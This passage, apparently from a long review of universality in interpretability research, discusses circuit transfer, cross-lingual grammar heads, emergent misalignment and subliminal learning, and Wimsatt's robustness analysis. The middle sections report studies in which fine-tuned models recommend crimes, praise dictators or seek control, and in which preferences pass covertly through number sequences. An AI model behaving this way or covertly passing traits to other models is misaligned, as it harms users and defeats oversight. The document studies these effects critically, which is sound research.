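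Other results from the same study weaken the case further. The name circuit in the table comes from prompts with the two names in either order. Rai and colleagues also found a circuit using only prompts that name the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the shop". In GPT-2 small, this second circuit scored 0.77 on the letter prompts, close to the 0.83 of the circuit found on those prompts. On prompts with three people, passive sentences and prompts with an extra sentence, it did better than the circuit found on each variant. Some of the differences between circuits must therefore come from the method of finding them. The threshold for failure does not allow for this, since it covers only the choice of test prompts and not the chance of finding a different circuit on fresh ones.

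### How much the overlap shows

Rai and colleagues also compared the circuits' connections directly. For each pair of circuits, they took the top 5% of connections in each and divided the number the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways.

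If each circuit has 1,000 connections, an overlap of 0.45 means they share about 620, and an overlap of 0.55 means about 710. Two random sets would share about 50. Two circuits found on separate halves of the prompts for one variant overlapped by 0.58, or about 730 shared connections. So the circuits that fail to transfer still share most of their connections, and the others overlap almost as much as two circuits found for the same variant.

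The gap of about 0.1 is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The lower median comes from only seven pairs, drawn from different tasks and models, with overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48. Overlap also doesn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three overlap by only 0.36, less than most of the seven, but each works as well on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. The model may have several routes to the same result, or many of the connections in the top 5% may contribute very little. Testing whether a circuit works on new prompts is more informative than counting the connections it shares with another circuit.

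### Grouping prompts before averaging

As an alternative, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and finding a separate circuit for each group. Their program scores every connection on each prompt and keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. It compresses each prompt's record to 20 numbers, groups prompts with similar records using a standard clustering method, and then averages within each group.

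Without seeing any labels, the program completely separated prompts from different tasks in all three models. It also largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs that fail both ways. In four of those pairs, the new circuits showed a clear division, with each explaining a different variant. Random groups produced a visible division in two. For the other pairs of variants, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

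In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters themselves, because the program tended to make too many when they didn't. A researcher with a new dataset would not know the right number. Rare mechanisms are also a problem, since one that affects 1% of the prompts will probably end up inside a larger cluster, where averaging can still remove it. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right. The method's main advantage is that it keeps each prompt's score long enough for someone to examine how the prompts differ.

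### Verb endings in 29 languages

How much sharing researchers find can also depend on what they measure. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement across 29 languages, using six models from five families. In the forms tested, verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages, such as Spanish, but not in four others, such as Swedish. English is in between, since it has "I speak" but "he speaks".

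The prompts ask for a verb form directly, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He". For each head, Gidi and colleagues ran a prompt with a different subject, replaced that head's output with its output on the original prompt, and measured the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the increase in the score of the right form. Minimal-pair recovery is the share of the original preference for the right form over the wrong one that the replacement restores. An invented example in Spanish, where *tú* takes the ending *-as* and *yo* takes *-o*, shows how the two can disagree:

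| Prompt | Score of *-as* | Score of *-o* | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tú* | 7 | 3 | | |
| *yo* | 2 | 6 | | |
| *yo*, with head A's output from *tú* | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| *yo*, with head B's output from *tú* | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Head A makes both endings more likely, so it looks more important than Head B by the first measure but irrelevant by the second. Head B has a smaller effect, but it helps the model choose between the endings.

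Gidi and colleagues averaged each head's effect over 50 prompts to map the important heads for each language, then correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. For languages with verb endings, the correlation under minimal-pair recovery averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Under target-logit recovery, it was lower and more variable. By that measure, languages with verb endings were more similar to each other than to languages without them. In all six models, English was more similar to the languages with verb endings in contexts that require "speaks" than in those that require "speak".

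The last result is good evidence that the sharing depends on the grammatical operation, because the language stays the same and only the need for an ending changes. But the models seem to reuse more of the machinery across languages for choosing an ending than for predicting the verb form in general, so a study that used only minimal pairs would tend to overstate how similarly a model produces verbs in two languages.

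Some of the study's choices also make agreement more likely. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. In one of their examples, this excludes the Spanish verb *conocer*, whose first-person form is the irregular *conozco*. Like Mendel's choice of traits, this filtering makes the effect easier to measure and removes cases where the mechanism might differ. They also ignored whether a head's effect was positive or negative, because they wanted to compare locations, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another would count as shared. Copy-suppression heads show that this difference in direction can matter a great deal.

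They report that heads important in two languages also divide their attention similarly, with an average similarity of about 0.93. A high score is easy to get here because the comparison uses only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else) and most of the attention goes to the third. If the measure is cosine similarity, the average profiles for languages with and without verb endings would score about 0.98 against each other.

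### When a published circuit mispredicts

A published circuit for a task identifies the components with the largest average effect in one model, on one set of prompts, compared with one kind of altered prompt. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts also call for a name, so their circuit explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it expects a name at all. The model ranks the correct name above the other on 99.3% of their prompts, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model gets 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both, an error the circuit wouldn't predict.

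A circuit can also work on prompts where its verbal description fails. Some of Rai and colleagues' prompts add a sentence that repeats the other name: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary was talking on the phone. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that removes every repeated name has no name left to output. Yet GPT-2 small gets 68.4% of these prompts right, and the circuit found on ordinary prompts explains its performance on them slightly better than the circuit found on the modified prompts does. Perhaps the heads suppress only the most recently repeated name. Both rules give the same answer on ordinary prompts, so averaging over those prompts could not tell them apart.

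Predictions about the effect of ablating heads can be wrong even on the original prompts. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. Someone using a circuit that listed only the heads active in the intact model would predict a much larger drop in performance than actually occurs. Wang and colleagues included these backup heads in their circuit, but report that it still fails the hardest tests of completeness.

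The published algorithm is a reasonable first guess at how a new model does a simple task, but researchers would need to measure again which heads are involved and the direction of their effects. Average faithfulness is a poor guide to the circuit's faithfulness on a new prompt unless that prompt resembles those used to find the circuit. Researchers could show these limits by publishing the circuit's faithfulness on each prompt along with the average. In the example of connection Q, this would show ten prompts at 11%, although the average is 91%.

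## Traits acquired in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers give a model a new trait and look for what changed inside it. One finding about such traits supports universality, and another counts against it. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice misbehave well outside the subject of the advice, and much of this misbehaviour depends on internal structure that the models share. But when a model picks up a preference from number sequences generated by another model, the strength of the effect depends heavily on whether the two began as the same model.

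### Bad advice and a shared direction

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to recommend crimes and praise dictators when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports.

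Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a common cause. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its bad answers and subtracted the average over its good ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Removing this direction from other misaligned models, trained on different data, made them behave better too. However, Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, notes that all the models came from the Qwen2.5 family. A direction only works untranslated between models with the same coordinates, so the result is about what different training does to one base model and is weak evidence about language models in general.

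Nadaf's experiments suggest that the structure exists before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once that the speaker was careful, and recorded the directions in which the activations differed. These sets of directions were similar across four unrelated topics. When he removed the directions throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

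This is good evidence that the bad training uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning the advice rather than from generalising it. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misbehaviour. The rest may depend on other parts of the model, or the intervention may be less effective after training.

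In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) searched for shared attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment. Of 368 heads, three ranked among the top five in all three models. If five heads were picked at random for each model, the chance of all three sets sharing at least one head would be roughly 1 in 1,000.

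They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. But each set of five includes two heads that appear in neither of the other sets, so these figures don't show how much the shared heads contribute. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads separately, but measured only the probability the models assigned to prewritten answers. On that measure, one model's head outputs could largely replace another's.

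### Personas in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reached a similar result with a much larger model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find those whose activity on 44 test questions rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

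The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. The feature can also give an early warning, since it was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

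The toxic persona explains much less about how the misaligned models differ. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Obviously wrong training answers tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong ones tended to activate a feature for understatement. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering it with a satire feature did increase them. Someone who measured only the toxic persona could tell that a model was misaligned, but not whether to expect criminal suggestions or false information.

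Wang and colleagues ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models, which favours features that many of them share. They say a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features, so the averaging probably did not create the main result. But it could still have excluded a feature from the top 1,000 if that feature matters in only one model.

### Training data that break the pattern

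The advice datasets all contain bad advice, but they also share a format in which a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. The insecure code dataset consists of programming tasks instead. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared format explains the high cosine similarities between directions, mostly above 0.8, that Soligo and colleagues had reported. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure code directions.

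They also rewrote the medical dataset as programming tasks. For example, a question about whether supplements affect someone's eligibility to donate blood became a request for a function that returns the answer. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.46, although the content was the same. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format either way cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

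A correction may not transfer between fine-tuned models even when they share a base model. The clearest evidence, though it is a single extreme case, is an ablation involving two fine-tuned versions of Olmo. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions have a similarity of −0.04, so removing one takes away less than 0.2% of the other's squared length. The increase therefore can't come from changing the medical direction itself, and the insecure-code direction evidently has a separate effect in the medical model.

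*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that misalignment is very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. The length of the training answers largely explained an early result in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately.

Variation is also large outside these specially made datasets. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with their originals, scoring each category of misalignment separately. Fine-tuning made the models riskier on average in many categories, but in many categories the standard deviation of the change was larger than its average. If the average increase were 2 points, the standard deviation were 4, and the changes followed a bell curve, about 31% of the fine-tuned models would have become safer in that category,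 and the family average would not show which ones.

### Testing the direction across model families

Syed fine-tuned four small models from different developers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on the same insecure code. He then counted how many of each model's answers to 115 non-programming questions contained code or references to insecure programming. Each original model gave four such answers, and the fine-tuned ones gave between 43 and 76. The increase is a side effect of the training rather than malice, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant to misalignment in the usual sense.

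Subtracting a model's own direction removed between 21 and 51 of these answers. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the four models. Syed then used a linear map to translate each model's direction into the others' coordinates. Six of the twelve translated directions worked, removing between 13 and 46 answers. However, random and perpendicular directions did about as well, so this result is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

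Without those controls, Syed could reasonably have concluded that several model families share a direction. He points out that Jiralerspong and Bricken did not use such controls when they steered Qwen with traits taken from Llama. His result doesn't prove that the families lack a common direction, because the linear map may have translated it badly. So far, the evidence for a convergent direction comes from fine-tuned versions of a common base model, mostly trained on data in a similar format.

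A researcher who recorded only what the medical, financial and sports models share would have found a real and useful direction, but would have had no warning that a direction from a differently formatted dataset could increase misbehaviour. If the researcher had added an insecure-code model to the comparison, the four models might have had no direction in common. The researcher might then have concluded that misalignment has no simple internal cause, even though Li and colleagues could reduce it in the medical model with that model's own direction.

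### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output although the output seems unrelated to the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers, and discarded any continuation that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, and a control student on numbers that the same model had written without the instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

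With Qwen2.5-7B, students often came to prefer the same animal as their teacher. The effect was stronger for politicians. Students whose teacher was told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control students. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's number sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Cloud and colleagues also reported that the effect largely disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) confirms this for a skill, counting letters. A Qwen3.6-35B student improved at the task after training on ordinary text from a Qwen teacher that had practised it, but a Nemotron student trained on that teacher's text did not. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

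### Why the same weights help

The proposed explanation rests on a theorem of Cloud and colleagues. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), if a student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

Let *δ* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be a matrix that describes how the outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

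Δ = *η JᵀJδ*

where *η* sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

*δ* · Δ = *η*‖*Jδ*‖²

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the preference affects the number outputs at all. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, even though it trains only on numbers.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*. Its number output is *u* + *v*, and its liking for owls is *u*. The teacher's *u* rises by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. Training the student to match this output raises both of its weights by 0.05, because both affect the output equally, so the student acquires half of the teacher's extra liking for owls. Now suppose another model has the same number output, but its liking for owls is *u* − *v*. The same training raises both weights by 0.05,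 which leaves this model's liking for owls unchanged.

Real students take many training steps and usually train only on the numbers the teacher wrote, so the theorem shows why the effect can occur but does not predict its strength. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, even though the teacher and student were the same model. Even in Qwen, the elephant, dog and tiger students named their own animal less often than the control students did.

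*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to predict which preferences will transfer. Animal preferences that direct steering couldn't produce, such as one for giraffes, did not transfer through number sequences either. A model's steering direction also made its own number sequences easier to predict, but did so less reliably for another model's sequences. This suggests that the parts of the direction that carry the preference are specific to each model.

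### How closely the models must match

Later experiments have found exceptions to the rule that teacher and student must match. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. The Llama result is small but hard to dismiss, although each setting had only one seed.

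Two models may be called "the same" because they share their random starting weights, their training data, or the order in which they saw that data. Tang and colleagues compared small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in one or more of these, and measured how much more likely each student became than its control to name the teacher's animal. The table shows how many students exceeded every control student, and the median gain among only those students. The typical gain across all students was therefore smaller wherever many of them did not exceed every control.

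| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
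| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair showed more transfer than chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But in Pythia, changing only the order of the training data cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. The theorem helps explain this drop because it requires teacher and student to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins. Two models that start pretraining with identical weights but see the data in a different order have different weights by then. In OLMo, sharing the data helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, so the ranking of these properties is not universal either.

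Models also seem to differ in which features of the data carry the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order. These numbers kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. A filter based on number frequencies might therefore give a Pythia student some protection but a Qwen student very little.

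Transfer is easier when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of its chosen words. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models, and 26 of 30 pairs of different models showed some transfer. But the probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it from the smaller Pythia to a larger one. Much of this transfer probably depends on the models' shared vocabulary, which they can have without matching weights.

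Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary in every model.

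### What a list of shared features would leave out

Suppose a researcher had compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B before the cat experiment and listed only the features they share. The list would probably have included features for cats, digits and sequences. Even if the list was entirely correct, the researcher would have had no reason to expect from it that the same numbers would give one model a strong liking for cats and the other a faint one. A list of features exclusive to each model, such as the political ones that crosscoders found, might not have helped either. The strength of the liking depends on how closely the student's weights match the teacher's, which cannot be determined from either model's features alone.

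The medical, financial and sports models in the misalignment experiments also probably share a direction partly because they all inherited it from one base model. The direction is universal within that family, but it may be specific to Qwen2.5, and only tests on other model families can show whether it is.

Such tests depend on accurate records of where models come from. Tang and colleagues wanted to use a published set of Pythia models that supposedly differed only in their starting weights, but they had to train their own after discovering that the published models had not used different seeds for those weights. A researcher who trusted the labels would probably have seen strong transfer between the published models and concluded that starting weights hardly matter.

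## When agreement across systems is evidence of a mechanism

The best defence of universality research comes from Wimsatt (1981), who argues in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that scientists tell real things from artefacts largely by checking whether independent methods agree. He calls a thing robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it give the same result. For example, we see and feel the edges of a table in the same place, and very few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

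Wimsatt also recommends this check to the scientists whose biases he lists. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* quotes him naming two remedies. One is robustness analysis, which he takes from the ecologist Richard Levins (1966). The other is to apply the same research methods at several levels of organisation at once, so that errors made at one level show up at another.

A robust result, one that holds under many different assumptions, is useful as well as trustworthy, because scientists can rely on it without knowing every detail of the system they are studying.

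Looking for what stays the same across systems is therefore not a mistake in itself. But under Wimsatt's procedure, a researcher who finds agreement must also determine how far it extends and what it depends on, and then explain the cases where it fails. Abstractive reification leaves out these later steps, and nobody can do them afterwards without a record of how the cases differ.

### Many methods or many models

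A result is robust, in the basic sense, when different methods agree on it. Applying several methods to one model tests whether a mechanism is really there. Most universality studies vary the models instead. Applying one method to many models shows how widely that method gives the same result, but if the method is faulty, it may give the same wrong result for every model.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account of one addition network in two ways, by fitting its scores and by removing parts of its output. Chughtai and colleagues mainly repeated the same kind of check across 56 networks and concluded that all of them multiply matrices. The number of networks did not answer Stander and colleagues' objection, because all 56 conclusions rested on the same interpretation of the evidence.

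A mechanism that exists in only one model can also be robust. The Qwen feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment appeared in dictionaries from several training runs, and steering with it changed what Qwen wrote. These are fairly different kinds of evidence, and neither requires Llama to have the feature. Robustness is therefore no reason to regard shared mechanisms as more real than those specific to one model.

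Wimsatt's definition covers some comparisons between systems. He counts a large-scale regularity as robust if it holds over many different small-scale states, and he wants researchers to find out which states would break it. Networks trained from different random seeds fit this description well. If their weights differ but they follow the same algorithm, the algorithm doesn't depend on the chance details of one training run. This is evidence for universality, as long as the researchers have identified the algorithm correctly.

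A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. If each of *m* independent methods has a probability *p* of failing, the probability that they all fail is *p*ᵐ. For three methods that each fail one time in five, this is 0.8%. Now let the methods share an assumption that is false with probability *s*, and that ruins all of them if it is false. The probability that they all fail becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ᵐ

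If *s* is 10%, the result for three methods is 10.7%, and adding more methods cannot bring it below 10%. Pseudo-robustness is agreement that looks independent but comes from a shared assumption, method or source.

### Twelve models of group selection

Wimsatt's main example of pseudo-robustness is the dispute over group selection. By the late 1970s, biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would matter only under extreme conditions that seldom occur in nature. The modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed, so their agreement looked impressive.

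Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. Group selection had a significant effect over a wide range of conditions, and it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. This conflict with the models led Wade to re-examine them in a 1978 review, where he identified five assumptions that many of them shared. Each of the twelve models made at least three, and five made them all.

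According to Wimsatt, all five assumptions are biologically unrealistic, and each one alone makes group selection look much weaker. One is that the trait depends on a single gene. Another is that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the more powerful source of selection.

The assumption that migrants from all groups mix has an especially clear effect. Slatkin and Wade (1978), in *Group selection on a quantitative character*, compared two ways animals might colonise a vacant site. In one, colonists are drawn at random from a common pool of migrants to which every population contributes. In the other, usually called the propagule model, all the colonists of a given site come from one population.

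For example, suppose a gene for cooperation has frequencies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in four groups of equal size. The average frequency is 0.5, and the variance between the groups (the average squared distance from 0.5) is 0.1. Ten animals, each with two copies of the gene, found each new group. If all ten come from one old group, and each old group founds the same number of new ones, the new frequencies scatter around the four old ones. Their variance is about 0.108, slightly higher than before because the founders are chosen at random.

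If the founders come from a pool in which the four groups have mixed equally, every new group has an expected frequency of 0.5. The new groups differ only by the luck of the draw, and their variance is

0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125

Mixing has removed almost 90% of the variance that the new groups would otherwise have had. With 100 founders instead of ten, the variance would be only 0.00125. A model that mixes the migrants every time therefore leaves group selection with very little variance to act on. Wimsatt compares this to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents, because each new group in the mixing models is roughly an average of all the old ones.

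A modeller who assumes that migrants mix needs a reason to think they do so in the population in question, and for natural populations that reason has to come from observation. *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* examined 60 subpopulations of a water flea. Younger and more isolated subpopulations were less genetically diverse and differed more from one another, as the propagule model predicts. Mixing is the right assumption in other cases. In *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, one of the procedures tested combines seven selected microbial communities and draws 21 new ones from the mixture.

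Wade's review removed most of the reason to treat the models' agreement as evidence. Biologists still dispute whether group selection is important in nature, and neither the review nor laboratory experiments on beetles can settle that question.

Some philosophers doubt that agreement between models is ever good evidence. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) describe critics who expect a close enough look at the models' assumptions to show that the agreement is illusory. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober object that robustness analysis tries to confirm a hypothesis without observing anything, which they say works only in unusual circumstances. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2006) answers them with a new account of the practice.

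Orzack and Sober's objection is weaker for neural networks. A mathematical model of group selection is a theory about animals, while a trained network is itself what researchers want to understand, so examining many networks does add observations. The worry about independence applies to both. Houkes and colleagues also note that finding a result to be fragile can be at least as valuable as finding it to be robust. If a result fails when one assumption changes, researchers know where to look for an explanation.

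### What compared networks have in common

Language models in a universality study usually share more than the mechanism being studied. They have learned from similar text and have nearly the same design. Often they also use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and researchers analyse them with the same method. Any of these similarities could produce agreement. To find out which ones do, researchers have to vary them and check whether the results still agree.

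| What changed | Comparison | What still agreed | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Nanda and colleagues' addition networks | The formula for scoring answers | The frequencies |
| Design | Zhong and colleagues' networks with fixed or variable attention | Adding with waves, in the networks they could classify | How the network combines the waves (Clock or Pizza) |
| Fine-tuning text | GPT-4o trained on bad advice or insecure code | Higher activity of the toxic persona feature | The kinds of misbehaviour |
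| Tokenizer, training text and design | Wilam's two code-writing models | The approximate ranking of grammatical constructs | The layers where code structure is most distinct |
| Seed of the sparse autoencoder | Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries for one layer | 42% of the dictionary features | The other 58% |

In the first four comparisons, the networks matched only in a general description of what they compute or represent. The details that differed are often the ones a researcher would need to predict a particular network's behaviour. The last comparison gives reason for caution about all such results, because the model did not change and the analysis alone produced a large difference. The analysis can also create agreement, as when every dictionary in a collection starts from the same seed.

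None of these comparisons changed the tokenizer alone. A clean test would train two models of the same design on the same text but with different tokenizers. Many universal neurons in GPT-2 respond to one piece of a word. If the other tokenizer never produces that piece, a neuron can't respond to it as a single token, and the match will disappear or take a different form. Matches between neurons that respond to a topic such as medicine should be more likely to persist.

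A method should also be able to detect disagreement where it exists. Wimsatt takes this requirement from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who worried that tests might agree only because they were insensitive to the traits they were meant to measure. Syed used random directions as a control for this when he translated misalignment directions between model families. Untrained networks are another useful control, because nothing a method finds in them can result from learning.

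Combining many observations can also remove something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened pictures of Mars by adding many images, which cancelled the random noise and made the planet's fixed features stand out. Mars's moon Deimos was never in the same place twice, so the procedure removed it along with the noise. The scientists knew Deimos was there and could adjust their program to find it.

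A study that compared networks head by head could miss induction heads in the same way, because they occupy different positions in networks trained from different seeds. Researchers can recover them by comparing what the heads do. But if only one network has a mechanism, averaging across networks will weaken its signal however well the researchers align the networks. Unlike the Mars scientists, they may not know that anything is missing.

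### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Agreement between models is most informative when it comes from the world they learned about rather than from choices their developers or researchers made. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that the world is the common cause. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data.

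To test this, they gave pictures to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in an image model, which are the pictures the model represents most similarly. They then did the same for its caption in a language model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with image models. The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, although chance agreement is much lower. If each list contained ten neighbours out of 1,000 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

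Their theoretical argument starts from an idealised case. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that events *a* and *b* occur close together, and let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be their separate probabilities. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. Under suitable conditions, such a model represents *a* and *b* with a similarity of

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

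This quantity is high for events that occur together more often than chance would predict. It depends on the events and not on how a model observes them, so an image model and a language model of this type would learn the same similarities if pictures and sentences both recorded every event without losing information. Huh and colleagues also expect capable models to converge because few representations suit many tasks at once, and larger models are better at finding them.

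Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences lose different information, and that AI developers' shared habits and hardware may push models towards similar designs. Comparing models trained on pictures with models trained on text is still a much tougher test than comparing models trained with different random seeds, because the training data differ so much. But the two sources are not fully independent, because people write captions to describe pictures, and a caption reflects what its writer found worth mentioning.

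Later tests support a weaker form of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate between different models' representations of text without showing it the same text represented in both models. This could hardly work unless the representations had a similar overall arrangement. However, the models had all learned from text, so we can infer little about whether image models would share that arrangement.

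*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common similarity measures tend to rise with network size even when the networks aren't more alike. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this agreement also falls substantially when the comparison uses millions of examples instead of about a thousand. This is partly because the nearest neighbours change as the set grows. Among 1,000 random pictures, a beagle's nearest neighbours are probably other dogs, which an image model and a language model can agree on. Among millions, they may be beagles in similar poses, and captions seldom describe poses.

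The remaining agreement about broad categories could well come from the world, but agreement between representations does not show that the models share algorithms or circuits. Two models can both represent beagles as similar to terriers and still use different procedures to answer a question about those breeds.

### Why a pattern recurs, and why one model did something

Shared structure can explain why a pattern recurs across models, but it may not explain why one particular model behaved as it did. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that a why-question can have several correct answers and that context helps determine what the question means. An explanation that correctly answers one of these questions can therefore be incomplete for the other without being false.

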